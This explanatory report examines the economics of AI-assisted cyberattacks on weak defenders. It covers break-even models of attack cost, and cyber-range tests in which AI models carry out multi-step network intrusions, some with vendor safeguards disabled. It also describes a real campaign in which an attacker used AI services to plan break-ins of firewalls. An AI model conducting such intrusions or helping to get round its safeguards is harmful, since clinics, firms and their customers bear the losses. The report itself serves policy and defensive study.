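# How cheap AI-assisted attacks change the balance between attackers and the weakest defenders

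## Attackers, defenders and the terms used to compare them

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal information, extort money or disrupt work that depends on the system. Most attacks used to take a trained person hours, and trained people have always been scarcer than badly protected systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that work. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about intruders with agentic attack frameworks, software in which AI agents carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human input. The frameworks are easy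 to obtain and the models that drive them are cheap, and none of the weaknesses under attack was new.

Old weaknesses mainly affect defenders who cannot fix them quickly, such as small firms, schools, hospitals, local governments, and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. When one of these defenders fails, its customers, patients or pupils usually suffer too. The questions of how much cheap attacks worsen these defenders' position and who should pay to improve it are only partly technical, and much of the useful work on them comes from economics.

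### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions for money tend to follow the same sequence, which specialists call the kill chain. The attacker first picks a specific target or searches the internet for any machine that runs a particular program, then gets in through a software fault or by fooling a person. The first machine is seldom the valuable one, so the attacker spreads to others on the same network, and finally copies data to sell or locks the owner out and demands payment. Every stage uses some of the attacker's resources, and the attack cost is the total labour, computing and tools spent on one attempt against one target. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that before capable AI, a person had to steer most of the stages because no two victims' networks are alike.

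A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program or in how it is set up. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes one. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet. Once the maker issues a patch, the flaw counts as "known". Attackers must then look for systems whose owners have not updated, according to the glossary in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. A patch therefore protects only those who install it, and its release gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was.

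Phishing is sending a message under a false identity to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Phishing is far more common. In the British government's yearly *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 38% of businesses reported phishing in the previous twelve months and 1% reported ransomware.

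The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much damage can occur between the release of a patch and its installation. WannaCry was ransomware that, after infecting one computer, spread to others on the network by itself. It reached hundreds of thousands of machines through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion and the ransom payments at about $250,000, so the victims lost some $16,000 for every dollar the attackers took. Only the attacker's gain, not the victims' loss, determines whether a criminal finds an attack worthwhile.

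The other case is Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records. On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a free component that Equifax used in its web applications. Equifax's staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Intruders entered through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before anyone noticed on 30 July. The company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory, but the company had adopted neither.

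### The offense-defense balance

The usual way to compare the two sides, the offense-defense balance, comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. For computer systems, the balance doesn't involve territory and is measured by how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of attacker spending.

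Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found two hidden assumptions in definitions of this kind. A single fixed ratio implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million, which need not be true. And both definitions treat success as certain or absent, although an attack may succeed in part or with some probability. Their replacement starts from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. Choose a level of success S that would satisfy the attacker. The balance is then

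R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S).

Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's money on top, so a larger number means an easier attack. The $3 million example gives one third.

R depends on D, so the same attacker with the same tools can face a different balance at every organisation. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker walks to the gap. In their model of attacks through undiscovered flaws, growth in both sides' spending helps the attacker while the sums are small, and helps the defender once they are large enough to cover nearly every gap. An organisation that spends little is therefore in the range where such growth helps the attacker, and it may not be able to increase its own spending at all.

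No set of accounts gives the ratio directly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Lohn also lists other things writers mean by the balance, including the damage done and the inconvenience of staying safe. The ratio is most useful for judging whether a change makes a particular defender's money go further or less far.

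### On average, and at the weak end

People who ask whether AI favours attackers may be asking about the average across all attackers and defenders, or about the organisations least able to respond. These questions can have different answers, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating them as one.

Experts tend to think attackers have the advantage for now, but are undecided about the longer term. Lohn collected nine standard arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, considered how AI would alter each, and concluded that no single answer applies to the whole field. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the American scientific academies, is more definite about timing. Searching for flaws, writing exploits and composing deceptive messages can easily be compressed into fewer steps, but checking alarms,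 coordinating teams and installing patches without breaking anything cannot, so attackers probably have the advantage in the near term. Over a longer period, defenders may gain the advantage because they can see their own systems in full and could have AI check them continuously.

None of that settles the balance for a village school. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology at Cornell, argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) that the balance makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Slayton attributes attackers' apparent built-in advantage largely to poor management by defenders, and argues that well-run organisations can make attacks on themselves expensive. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly distinguish a "dyadic" balance between two particular parties from a "systemic" one between typical parties.

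Invented figures show how far the two can diverge. Suppose a bank spends $10 million on defence and an attacker needs $5 million to get in, while a clinic spends $10,000 and an attacker needs $5,000. R is 2 for both. AI then helps the bank find and repair its flaws, which raises the attacker's cost to $8 million and lowers R to 1.25. The clinic changes nothing, the cost of attacking it falls to $500, and R rises to 20. Measured by total dollars, the balance has moved toward defence, but measured by the number of organisations, it has moved sharply toward attack, because there are many more clinics than banks.

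In May 2025 the NCSC judged that there was only a remote chance of everyone having AI for defence by 2027, and that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. Murphy and Stone go further and say that it hardly matters for the second group who gains more from AI, because an attacker who invests will beat a defender who does not, whatever defensive tools are on sale.

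### Who the weak defenders are

In the rest of this report, a weak defender is an organisation with little money, staff or ability to improve its security quickly. Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations" and contrast them with "leading-edge" ones, which take the risk seriously and can act on it in time. The gap between the two is large. Google has used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program that Google does not own, early enough for the flaw to be fixed before release. Large banks and technology firms keep teams on watch around the clock. Smaller organisations, as Lohn notes, cannot afford large teams or the most talented people, though many of them run parts of critical infrastructure or supply companies that do.

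Murphy and Stone quoted the 2025 edition of the British survey to show how common weak defence is. In that edition, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and 19% had trained staff in the past year. In the 2026 edition, based on interviews from August to December 2025, the figures were 34%, 47% and 19%.

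| Share of UK organisations with each measure, 2025/2026 | All businesses | Medium | Large | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| Two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| Formal plan for responding to an incident | 25% | 57% | 76% | 19% |

Most British businesses are micro businesses, with fewer than ten employees, and they pull the overall figures down. Only 14% of them had trained staff and 21% had an incident plan, though their use of two-factor login rose from 35% to 43% in a year. Small businesses, the next size up, got worse on several measures, and the share that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%. These answers also describe policies, which businesses may not follow in practice, and Equifax was breached despite having a policy.

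When the survey's interviewers asked micro businesses for the person most responsible for security, they usually reached the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and in 3% of cases someone in an IT job. One owner had asked their grandchildren for advice. Outside providers handle security for 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones, so these businesses depend on work they may be unable to judge.

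Large businesses were more likely than micro businesses to identify a breach or attack in the year (69% against 42%). This fits Murphy and Stone's view that many weak organisations have been safe because attacking them was not worth the effort. It fits equally well with the possibility that small firms fail to notice attacks. Only 48% of all businesses do any monitoring of their systems or users, against 91% of large ones.

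Size is an imperfect guide to how well an organisation protects itself. Equifax had a security department, regular audits and plenty of money, but Murphy and Stone still treat it as typical of the trailing edge because it could not turn warnings into action. Their category includes organisations that could protect themselves but do not, as well as those that want to but cannot. This difference matters for any remedy, because a penalty may get the first kind to act but only leave the second poorer. The survey also leaves out public hospitals, councils and volunteer software maintainers, so these percentages apply to them only roughly at best.

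### When the guard does not bear the loss

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) explains why an organisation that could afford better security might not buy it, and the economic study of the subject rests on that explanation. The paper argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are especially likely to fail when the person who guards them is not the person who suffers from the failure. Hospital directors and insurers, for example, buy medical record systems with accounts, costs and research in mind, but the privacy at stake belongs to the patients. The argument explains less about a clinic that would itself be ruined by an attack and has nobody to install patches, because that clinic lacks money and skill.

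Three terms from economics describe how the people who guard a system can differ from those who suffer when it is attacked. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not make the decision. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution and borrow an example from the economist Hal Varian. A person might well pay $20 for a program that stops a virus from wiping the disk, but not for one that stops a virus that only uses the machine to attack Microsoft's website.

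A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. The Apache project's patch for Struts was a public good. Any company could install it for free and leave the search for the next flaw to someone else. In a model by Varian that Anderson and Moore describe, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free-ride.

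Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A firm with insurance against cyberattacks may put off updates because it knows that the insurer will pay for a break-in and cannot monitor the firm's computers day to day. Moral hazard also occurs outside insurance. Anderson and Moore give the example of British banks, which grew careless about cash-machine fraud while their customers bore the losses.

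## How a lower attack cost brings more targets within reach

Bad incentives leave many systems poorly guarded, but a poorly guarded clinic is harmed only if somebody attacks it. Criminals who attack for money choose targets by expected profit, so more organisations become worth attacking when an attempt gets cheaper.

### The break-even value

The calculation needs four quantities. The attack cost c is what the attacker spends on one attempt, and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The payoff V is the money that a successful break-in can yield. The cash-out cost k is the cost of turning the break-in into usable money, including negotiation and laundering. The attacker spends c every time but k only after a success, so an attack pays when

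p(V − k) > c.

Dividing by p and moving k to the other side gives

V > c/p + k.

The right-hand side is the break-even value, the smallest payoff at which attacking is worth the cost. The term c/p is the average cost per success, including failed attempts. At p = 2%, an attacker pays for fifty attempts, on average, to get one success.

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, use the same condition, without a cash-out cost, to work out how good a defence must be to make attacks unprofitable. It must stop more than 1 − c/V of them, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the value of the target. For a target worth $10,000, the defence must stop more than 50% of attempts if each costs $5,000, and more than 99% if each costs $100.

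For illustration, suppose an attacker has many possible targets instead of one, p is 2%, and the share of targets worth more than V dollars is 1,000/V. Then one target in ten is worth more than $10,000, and one in a thousand is worth more than $1 million.

| Attack cost c | Cash-out cost k | Break-even value | Share of targets worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $250,000 | 0.4% |
| $100 | $0 | $5,000 | 20% |
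| $5,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | 0.33% |
| $100 | $50,000 | $55,000 | 1.8% |
| $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 2% |

If cashing out costs nothing, cutting the cost of an attack from $5,000 to $100 multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by fifty. If cashing out costs $50,000, the same cut multiplies the number by about five and a half, and even a free attack would bring only 2% of targets within reach. The effect of AI on weak defenders therefore depends on which of the attacker's costs it lowers, since any cost it doesn't lower limits the damage.

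The example also assumes the attacker knows what each target is worth before attacking. Real attackers usually don't, which is a large part of why so many careless people have never had a serious attack.

### Why most careless users escaped

Close to two billion people were using the internet when Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Many of them neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. This puzzled Herley because the traditional picture of computer security, in which a determined attacker tries everything until something works, implies far more victims. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), he pointed out that this picture cannot hold for everyone, since even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to deal with.

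Herley's explanation is based on how costs grow with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a self-spreading virus, doubling that number adds very little to the cost. A non-scalable attack needs some effort for each victim, so doubling the number doubles the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley's advice that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

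The slides *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010) compare the reach of mass and targeted attacks, using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, reaching 350 million people cost $2,800. An attacker who instead spends an hour on each person, and values that hour at the American minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money.

A targeted attacker needs victims of far above average value to make the attack worthwhile, and there are few of them. According to Herley, wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, and attacking anyone else lowers the attacker's return. Most people therefore never face most kinds of attack, however clever the attack or weak their defences.

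The attacker also has to find the few profitable targets. Herley treats this as a classification problem, like screening for a rare disease. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find visible signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. The equivalent ratio for mammograms, after decades of research, is about 14.5. An attacker who is selective enough to make a profit also ignores most of the profitable targets, because few of them show signs that strong.

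Suppose that 2% of a bank's customers use a pet's name as their password, and that an attacker can discover the pet's name for 5% of customers. If customers who use the name as a password are no easier or harder to research than the rest, the guess works on one customer in a thousand. If the research costs $1 per customer, the attacker spends $1,000 for each account opened, which is more than many accounts would yield. The customers with bad passwords are safe mainly because the attacker cannot tell them apart from the 98% who chose something else.

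Every step of this explanation depends on what an attempt costs, and a lower cost lets attackers get by with less accurate target selection. If the cost of researching a customer's pets falls to two cents, each opened account costs $20. More generally, if an attempt costs one-fiftieth as much and a success pays the same, an attacker can accept one success in 1,000 attempts instead of one in 20. If one target in 10,000 is good, the signs used to pick targets then need to be only ten times as common among good targets as among the rest. Mammograms already do better than that at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it.

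### What happens when labour is no longer scarce

Murphy and Stone apply similar reasoning to the weak organisations that attackers left alone. After a year without an attack, managers had no reason to raise the next year's security budget. Murphy and Stone call this kind of safety "security by obscurity" and attribute it to the human labour an attack required, the small number of people trained to do it, and the threat of arrest. They argue that AI weakens all three protections at once.

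AI lowers the cost of an attack most directly by saving labour. An attacker who can hand control of an intrusion to an AI system no longer spends skilled hours on each victim. This matters most when many targets become vulnerable at once, as when someone publishes a batch of stolen passwords or finds a flaw in a popular product. Before AI, an attacker who could get into 10,000 systems had time to exploit only a few. AI also shortens the work after entry, because it can pick out the files worth stealing or destroying.

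The number of attackers grows because AI can help a beginner do work that used to take years of study. Murphy and Stone suggest that well-paid software jobs kept many capable people out of crime, though less so in countries without a large technology industry. Someone who never had those skills may earn much less from honest work, and so have less reason to avoid crime.

AI also makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused code, file-naming habits, and working hours that hint at a time zone. An AI system can write new code each time and work around the clock, and it may have no information about its operator to reveal. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually but think attackers will gain in the short term. In the break-even model, the risk of arrest adds to the cost of each attempt, so a smaller risk has the same effect as a lower c.

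Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion about labour in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, and add that AI agents need not be expert hackers to be dangerous. The model supports this point. If an agent succeeds half as often as a person but costs one-fiftieth as much, c/p still falls to one twenty-fifth of its old level. Unreliability keeps AI out of many legitimate jobs, but it matters little to a criminal as long as a failed attempt is cheap and has no other consequences.

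Murphy and Stone consider the objection that attackers have been holding back on purpose to avoid provoking a government into hunting them down. They doubt that this restraint would last, because it would be harder to coordinate among more attackers and because attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the alleged attackers said they had not intended to cause widespread shortages.

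A more serious difficulty is that Murphy and Stone's main evidence for a shortage of labour is indirect. They observe that there are many more vulnerable firms than attacks, and infer that a shortage of trained attackers must have limited the number of attacks. But the same pattern would appear if criminals left small firms alone because turning a break-in into money was too hard or costly. In that case, cheaper break-ins would change much less. Both explanations are probably partly true.

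### Making small victims worth more

AI could also raise V, the payoff from a target, which would make more targets worth attacking even where cutting the attack cost further would add few. In the illustrative example with a $50,000 cash-out cost and a $100 attack cost, doubling the payoff from every target raises the share worth attacking from 1.8% to 3.6%, while making the attack free would raise it only to 2%.

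In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. Much of that cost is the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million. Criminals have therefore had to choose between treating millions of victims identically and studying one rich victim closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, let criminals study many victims closely at once.

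Ransomware is the standard example of an attack that works on many people, because almost everyone wants their files back. But a victim's files are seldom what they would pay most to protect, and a victim with good backups may not pay at all. WannaCry collected roughly a dollar or less for each machine it infected. Herley reports that criminals sold control of infected computers in rich countries for $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents each. Such low prices suggest that buyers had no efficient way to find out what any one machine contained.

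Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find passwords in half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, of which just under 70% were real. A language model found over 600, of which more than 95% were real. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so the extra passwords were worth finding only if each could earn the attacker more than about 40 cents.

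In another test, a stronger model read each employee's correspondence and described the people they wrote to. It correctly inferred from the tone and subject of many separate messages that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which no conventional tool could have recognised. A blackmailer could set a price for keeping such a secret based on the person involved. But to find it, a blackmailer would have had to process all 150 people's mail, which would have cost several thousand dollars.

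Rare targets are therefore a problem within stolen data too. Carlini and colleagues searched a million random images from the internet for sensitive financial documents, at about a cent an image, and found 12 real ones. That is more than $800 per document, not counting the time people spent rejecting false hits. Searching 680 recordings of Enron's phone calls and meetings cost at most $15 and found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, or at most $5 each. Enron's recordings contained an unusual amount of incriminating talk, so a search of an ordinary firm's calls would find less for the money.

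Little-used software has been safe for much the same reason as small firms. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions that each had fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54, and human reviewers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting labor. Carlini and colleagues judged that too expensive to be worthwhile for a criminal, given that large companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 for a report of a similar flaw.

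When the developers were told about the problem, only one replied and fixed it. A cheap search for flaws in such software would therefore cover many projects whose maintainers may never respond to a warning.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that several of their attacks were not yet profitable, but argued that falling prices would change that. A small model available when they wrote already beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so the paper's dollar figures probably overstate what the same searches cost now. The experiments didn't measure what a blackmailer would actually collect, because nobody in them had to pay.

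### The costs of getting paid

A criminal who has broken in still has to turn access into money, and AI helps with some parts of that more than others. Stolen bank passwords are the best-studied case. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that emptying someone else's account is extremely hard because a bank can reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. The thief needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the money comes out of the mule's account.

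Herley notes that a mule can handle only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the trade far more than the supply of passwords does. This would explain reports that stolen bank logins were offered for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. In the model's terms, k was large, and a cheaper way to steal passwords would have added to a stock that criminals already could not use.

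Managing mules takes work. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a gang that ran recruitment websites and gave each new mule days or weeks of pointless tasks before sending any money, apparently to weed out unreliable people. A mule who turned up late could cost the gang the whole transfer, since the victim's bank would try to recover whatever was still in the account. An AI system could write the advertisements, assign the tasks and send the reminders, but it cannot withdraw cash at the bank or supply an unlimited number of people with genuine accounts.

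An experiment by Carlini and colleagues also shows that AI can make the labour of an attack nearly free without removing the target's security checks. For about $3, a model operated a real bank's website well enough to fill in a $500 transfer. The bank would have stopped an actual theft at that point, because it asks the customer for a second confirmation before paying anyone new.

Extortion avoids much of this because victims send the money themselves and can send it in cryptocurrency, outside the banks. Carlini and colleagues name Bitcoin as an earlier technology that changed the economics of crime, and they consider ransomware relatively cheap to cash out because criminals can get ready-made tools for managing the ransom demand. If they are right, k is much lower for extortion than for bank theft, and a fall in attack cost should increase extortion the most. Small firms, hospitals and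 councils are natural targets because they hold data and need their systems every day.

k also includes the cost of negotiation, which AI probably lowers a good deal. Herley gives the example of the "Nigerian prince" fraud, which begins as mass email and then turns into slow, individual persuasion of whoever answers. Persuading each victim used to take a person's time, which limited how many victims one gang could handle. The work consists almost entirely of writing messages, which language models do cheaply in many languages. The same is true of haggling over a ransom.

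AI seems to help least with laundering. Stolen money must still reach somebody who can spend it, through exchanges, banks or money mules that governments can watch. Because the payment may identify an attacker even when the intrusion does not, the risk of arrest falls by less than Murphy and Stone suggest in their argument about hidden identities.

Competition among attackers sets a further limit. *Small World*, a theoretical paper on attackers who share a pool of victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the shortfall grows as good victims become rarer. If AI brings in many new attackers, each can expect a lower V, and some will give up. This limits criminals' incomes more than victims' losses. For example, a clinic that two gangs attack in the same month has to recover twice, even if the second gang finds nothing to take.

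## What tests and recorded attacks show about AI and attack costs

The break-even model predicts that cheaper attempts make more targets worth attacking, but it doesn't estimate how far the cost has fallen, and real attackers may not behave as it assumes. Three claims need separate evidence: that AI has lowered the cost of an attempt, that attackers make more attempts as a result, and that victims lose more. Criminals could adopt a cheaper method without attacking anyone new, and if they do make more attempts, most of the extra ones could fail.

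### The price of an attempt

The most exact cost figures come from cyber ranges, simulated networks that people or AI systems can attack without harming anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model works alone with standard security-testing tools. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that developers count when charging for their models.

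AISI now estimates that the work would take a human expert about 20 hours. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research paper on the range, gives 14 hours, so the human time used in the comparison is only a rough estimate.

The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. An attacker can therefore get further by spending more money, without gaining expertise, but each additional step costs more than the last.

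In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

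*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of a full attempt by the best public models at about £65. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar figure, roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At $50 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000, more than ten times as much as the AI's attempt. But neither Opus model ever reached the end of the cyber range used in the test. If only a finished attack earns money, repeating the $85 attempt would not pay at that success rate of zero.

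Mythos Preview did complete the attack, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic might charge five times as much for it as for an Opus model. At that price, a run would cost about $425, and a successful attack would cost about $1,400 at a success rate of 3 in 10 or $700 at 6 in 10. In the spring of 2026, then, a complete attack by AI cost about as much as one by the $50-an-hour expert. The AI's main advantage was that an attacker could start a hundred runs at once without finding a hundred experts.

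By December the cost per success had fallen well below the expert's, even on a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a range with stronger security and no planted way in. Its protections include a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, for $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

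| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | about $85 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

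Some of the success on Zero Energy came from the set-up. An error in the range let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked any patch issued since September. The $168 also leaves out the cost of getting around the safeguards that OpenAI applies for ordinary customers, because AISI had disabled them. A criminal would have to get around them, which takes time and risks a ban, or use a weaker model without safeguards.

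Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in the first half of 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get far. On short hacking tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual bills may differ.

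Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It was much worse at writing exploits. In a test on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. That weakness protects organisations that patch promptly more than others, because working exploits for old flaws often circulate already.

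If the lag of four to seven months persisted, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps closed models have made since April.

### Networks that fight back

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responds to alerts.

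The tests had no responders, so the results are hard to apply to a bank with staff on watch around the clock. This is a smaller problem for weak defenders, since fewer than half of British businesses do any monitoring. But the simulated networks differ from those of small organisations in other ways. A shop with five employees may have no internal network of 20 machines to move through. Most organisations also rely on cloud services to manage logins, and Zero Energy has none. The simulated networks are more like those of a medium-sized company, or a hospital with its own servers, than those of a micro business.

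In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. In a military exercise, the defender reduced the number of machines taken over from 16 to zero. On a company network, it reduced the number by 45% and tripled the time the attack took, but did not stop it.

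A small model that an organisation could run on its own computers defended the simpler networks as well as a leading model did. On the company network it detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model, but then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. This kind of failure matters for weak defenders because they are more likely to install one cheap product and leave it alone than to employ someone who can fix it when it fails. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for the company that supplied the larger networks, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI defence works. The experiments also predate the models that solved Zero Energy.

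*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports a more independent test. It uses eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some of the networks have protective software or honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders. The best of six AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow a break-in, and 46.3% when given detailed hints. The systems set off honeypots and left warning signs, but they got past some of the protective software.

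Active defence lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but cheap attempts limit how much that helps. If defenders stopped 95% of attempts that cost $168 each, an attacker would spend an average of $3,360 for each success, still much less than a hospital might pay to recover its files. Failed attempts also take up defenders' time, since somebody has to check the alerts.

### One attacker and 600 firewalls

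The clearest real-world example of how a criminal uses AI is a campaign from early 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall is a device that controls which traffic may enter a network. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the devices' control pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords and no second factor.

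The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan each stage and sort the stolen data. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. In several organisations the attacker obtained every password in the central login system and then targeted the backup servers. Ransomware gangs often target backups before they encrypt anything, because a victim with good backups has less reason to pay.

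AWS rated the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that owners had patched or closed off, and the attacker could not fix an exploit that did not work. When a network was well protected, the attacker gave up and tried an easier one. The break-even model predicts this behaviour, because an attacker who can try another target for almost nothing would waste money by persisting with a difficult one.

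It is harder to establish how much AI increased the campaign's size. AWS judged that the same reach would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. But criminals could search the internet for devices with weak passwords long before chatbots existed, and an attacker with older software might have found many of the same firewalls. AI probably contributed more after the first break-in, when the attacker needed a separate plan for each network. AWS describes preparations for ransomware but no actual ransom, so the campaign is better evidence about attempts than about losses.

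### ARTEX and other attack frameworks

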